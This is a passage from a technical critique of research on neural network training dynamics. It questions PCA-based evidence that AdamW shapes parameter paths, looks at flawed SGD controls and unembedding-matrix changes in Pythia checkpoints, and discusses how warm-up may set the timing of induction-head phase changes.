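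The same caution applies to the updates. Xu finds that the movement over 200 steps has a cosine with PC1 of 0.15 to 0.32 early in training, whereas a single-batch gradient has a cosine of about 0.01. Xu takes this gap as evidence that the optimiser creates the direction. However, PC1 is built from the 50 such movements in the run. If these were perpendicular and equally long, their squared cosines with PC1 would add up to 1, giving a typical cosine of 0.14. Adding up 200 independent steps would also raise the cosine about 14-fold (√200), so accumulation alone could produce much of the gap. For one block, though, Xu plots gradient cosines of only about 0.0004, and if that figure is right, accumulation explains much less.

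The reported angle of 71 degrees between the early and late directions is the clearest departure from a random walk, in which they would be perpendicular. Because 71 degrees is less than 90, it isn't evidence of an unusually sharp turn. But Xu ignores the sign of the cosine, so the path could have turned by 71 degrees and continued slightly in the early direction, or turned by 109 degrees and gone partly back. The reversal near step 5,100 makes 109 degrees more likely.

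### Did the change of objective cause the reversal?

The reversal came about 1,100 steps after Xu doubled the weight of the recall task, and Xu attributes it to that change. If the updates reverse along PC1, the PC1 coordinate has to fall, and Xu's power-law fits imply that it fell by about 9 per cent between steps 6,000 and 10,000. In one place, however, the preprint contradicts this by describing the coordinate as growing monotonically.

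The path had started to leave its early direction before the objective changed. Xu measured the main direction in sliding windows of about 2,000 steps. Its cosine with the early direction was 0.83 in the window centred on step 1,100, 0.61 at step 2,300 and 0.02 at step 3,500. The second window ends well before step 4,000. A random walk would show a similar decline, because its PC1 depends mostly on the first steps and hardly at all on the last ones.

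Xu also trained models for 4,000 steps without changing the objective. With the usual β₂ of 0.95, the PC1 coordinate stopped growing in the second half of the run. In the 10,000-step run, it was still growing clearly between steps 2,000 and 4,000, although the objective was the same over those steps. The runs probably differ because Xu fitted PC1 separately to each one. A random walk's PC1 coordinate also levels off towards the end of whichever run PC1 is fitted to, so the levelling doesn't require a change of objective. The learning-rate schedules may also have differed.

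A random walk's PC1 coordinate would level off without falling, so the later retreat needs another explanation, which could be weight decay. Between steps 4,000 and 10,000, weight decay at Xu's settings would shrink the existing parameter values by about two-thirds if new gradients did not restore them. It should therefore bring the parameters partway back once the gradients stop pushing in the early direction. The two-thirds estimate is calculated from the published learning rate and weight decay, and Xu did not test this explanation.

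A 10,000-step run with the weight kept at 2 would be a good control. If its updates also reversed near step 5,100, the change of objective would not be necessary for the reversal. Another run could change the objective at step 6,000 to test whether the reversal moves by about 2,000 steps. For both runs, the PC1 direction should be fitted to the first 4,000 steps only, because fitting it to the whole run lets later movement influence the axis.

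### Comparisons with SGD and other settings

Xu's main evidence that AdamW is responsible comes from replacing it with SGD. Between steps 600 and 2,000, PC1 accounted for 61.5 per cent of the AdamW path but for 100 per cent of the SGD paths. Because the SGD paths were straighter, Xu concludes that AdamW's scaling creates the richer geometry. However, the SGD models hardly learned. After 4,000 steps, their losses were 8.1 without momentum and 5.1 with it, compared with 1.6 for AdamW.

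Weight decay alone predicts how far the SGD models moved. Models of this kind usually start with weights that have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the 25 million weights in Xu's analysis would start at a distance of about 100 from zero. The table applies the shrinkage formula to this distance, with the gradients' contribution set to zero.

| SGD run | Initial weights left at step 600 | Left at step 2,000 | Predicted movement | Reported movement |
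|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 94% | 54% | 41 | 40.2 |
| With momentum | 55% | 0.2% | 55 | 54.2 |

The close match suggests that both models' attention and MLP weights were shrinking towards zero in a straight line, which explains the 100 per cent. Momentum sped up the shrinkage because it applied each pull towards zero about ten times. By step 2,000, the weights that Xu was measuring in the model trained with momentum had shrunk almost to zero, which would explain why they barely moved afterwards.

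Xu matched the models' losses to make the comparison fairer, but a model whose weights have collapsed is a poor control at any loss. A useful SGD run would need much weaker weight decay and a learning rate at which the model learns well.

The β₂ experiment has a similar problem at its extreme, β₂ = 0. Xu describes this setting as removing the scaling, but it makes v equal to the square of the current gradient, so AdamW still divides the momentum by the size of that gradient. When the gradient is tiny, the step becomes enormous, so the run tests unstable scaling rather than no scaling. The parameters moved more than 1,000 times as far as usual, and the model failed at the recall task.

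The less extreme settings are more informative. Lowering β₂ from 0.99 to 0.80 reduced PC1's scaled share from 68.8 to 63.8 per cent and the best accuracy on the recall task from 0.95 to 0.68. The optimiser's settings therefore affect the shape of the path, but their effect on PC1 is fairly small. None of these runs tests whether AdamW causes a bend near the time induction heads form, because Xu did not determine when they formed.

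### Movement of the unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix converts the model's final internal vector into a score for each token, so it links the parameters directly to the outputs. *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) follows this matrix through the public checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

One measure takes the ten directions in which the rows of the matrix vary most and compares them between neighbouring checkpoints. It is 0 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 1 if they are perpendicular. A single direction that rotated by 30 degrees would give 0.5. The measure was highest between steps 128 and 256 in the two smaller models, and between steps 256 and 512 in the largest.

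A second method breaks the matrix into thousands of features, each shared by a group of tokens, and identifies a period when several kinds of change coincide. In all three models, this period fell between steps 512 and about 1,600. In the 160-million-parameter model, broad word categories such as nouns for animals also became recognisable in the matrix by step 1,000.

The table places these periods beside the approximate dates for induction heads and the pivot. Dates from other models are only a rough guide.

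| Event | Pythia steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Main unembedding directions move most | 128 to 512 | 0.3 to 1.1 billion |
| Estimated onset of induction heads | about 390 | about 0.8 billion |
| Unembedding features reorganise | 512 to about 1,600 | 1.1 to 3.4 billion |
| Warm-up ends | 1,430 | 3.0 billion |
| Pivot, by its date in the models of Olsson and colleagues | 1,190 to 2,380 | 2.5 to 5 billion |
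| Induction heads present in Pythia 1B | 3,000 at the latest | 6.3 billion at the latest |

The largest movement of the main directions begins before the estimated onset of induction heads. Its timing better matches the stage when Pythia is closest to simple n-gram predictors, between steps 64 and 256. The later reorganisation overlaps with both the formation of the heads and the end of warm-up, so we can't tell from its timing which of them matters.

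The unembedding matrix can affect when a change appears in the outputs. In Pythia 6.9B at step 512, a simple classifier could determine from the internal vector, with almost perfect accuracy, whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model's own accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" was still at chance. The information was in the vector, but the unembedding matrix didn't yet use it.

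This delay could shift or sharpen a bend in the first thousand steps, but it is less likely to explain the pivot. When *Learning to Read Out* combines Pythia 1B's internal vectors from step 256 with the unembedding matrix from step 1,000, the average loss over text in nine languages falls by 1.5 nats. From step 1,000 onwards, the model's own matrix or the one from the next checkpoint works best, and switching gains at most about 0.1 nats. So the matrix had largely caught up with the internal vectors by the time of the pivot. Most of the early gain comes from languages written in scripts other than Latin and Cyrillic, and the switch makes predictions of English worse.

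Researchers who apply PCA to Pythia 1B should also watch for the checkpoint at step 116,000, which looks faulty. With the internal vectors held fixed, the loss is 2.5 nats using the matrix from step 102,000, 5.6 using the one from step 116,000, and about 3 using the one from the next checkpoint examined. The faulty-looking checkpoint could by itself produce a sharp but meaningless kink in the path.

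### Warm-up and other scheduled changes

Olsson and colleagues write that their phase change doesn't appear to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay. But each of the two windows they give for it includes such a change. In the small models, warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the first window, 1 to 3 billion tokens. They also reduced weight decay at step 4,750, or about 5 billion tokens, at the very end of the second window, 2.5 to 5 billion.

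Neither scheduled change alone is likely to cause the pivot. The reduction in weight decay slightly changed the loss curves at the same step in every model, as one would expect of a purely scheduled effect. The one-layer models had the same warm-up but no pivot. Warm-up also has little effect on the turn that PCA produces by itself. If the steps grow during the first 15 per cent of a run and then stay constant, the turn in PC2 still comes about halfway through in the random-walk calculation.

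Warm-up could still affect when the pivot happens. All the 160-million-parameter Pythia runs left their first stage at step 2,000, the first saved checkpoint after warm-up ends. A shared schedule would explain why they all left at the same checkpoint, but so could the wide spacing of the checkpoints.

#### An experiment with the learning rate

*Learning to Read Out* tests this more directly. It trains models of 31 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order, with the learning rate of the unembedding matrix multiplied by 0.25, 1 or 4. The matrix changed earlier when its learning rate was higher. Its features typically peaked at step 128 with a multiplier of 0.25, at step 64 with 1 and at step 32 with 4. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats.

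A fourfold increase in the learning rate thus halved the time to the peak. This is expected during warm-up if the timing depends on the accumulated learning rate, which is the sum of the rates at all steps so far. The learning rate rises in proportion to the step number, so the sum rises with the square of the step number. Multiplying every rate by four therefore makes the sum reach a given value in half the steps.

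The step at which the features' strengths changed fastest follows the same pattern. In the last column of the table, which is calculated from the published schedule, one unit equals one step at the ordinary full learning rate.

| Learning rate of the matrix | Step of fastest change | Accumulated learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times ordinary | 2,048 | 333 |
| Ordinary | 1,024 | 367 |
| 4 times ordinary | 512 | 367 |

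The agreement is striking, but each setting has only one training run, and the step number mostly doubles from one checkpoint to the next. In the ordinary run, the change was also almost as fast at step 2,048 as at step 1,024.

A fourth run halved the warm-up from 1,430 steps to 715. The feature peak stayed at step 64 and the fastest change at step 1,024, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of warm-up. If the accumulated learning rate controls the timing, halving the warm-up would move the peak only to about step 45 and the fastest change to about step 720. Both shifts are smaller than the gap between neighbouring checkpoints.

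A fifth run had a warm-up four times as long as usual. The published comparison leaves it out because training stopped before the learning rate reached its peak. It may be the most useful run for this question because the predicted dates, about steps 128 and 2,048, are each one checkpoint later than in the ordinary run. Its checkpoints are public, so researchers could test the prediction without training a new model. They could also check all five models for induction heads and for a bend in their outputs, although the checkpoints are sparse in the period that matters.

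By the same reasoning, if the phase change in Olsson and colleagues' small models depends on the accumulated learning rate, and it happens at 2.5 billion tokens with the original warm-up, doubling the warm-up should delay it to about 3.25 billion. With checkpoints every 0.05 billion tokens, this shift would be easy to see. It would show that the schedule helps determine when the bend happens. But doubling the warm-up would probably also delay induction heads and the departure from n-gram predictors, so we couldn't tell from this experiment which of these bends the path.
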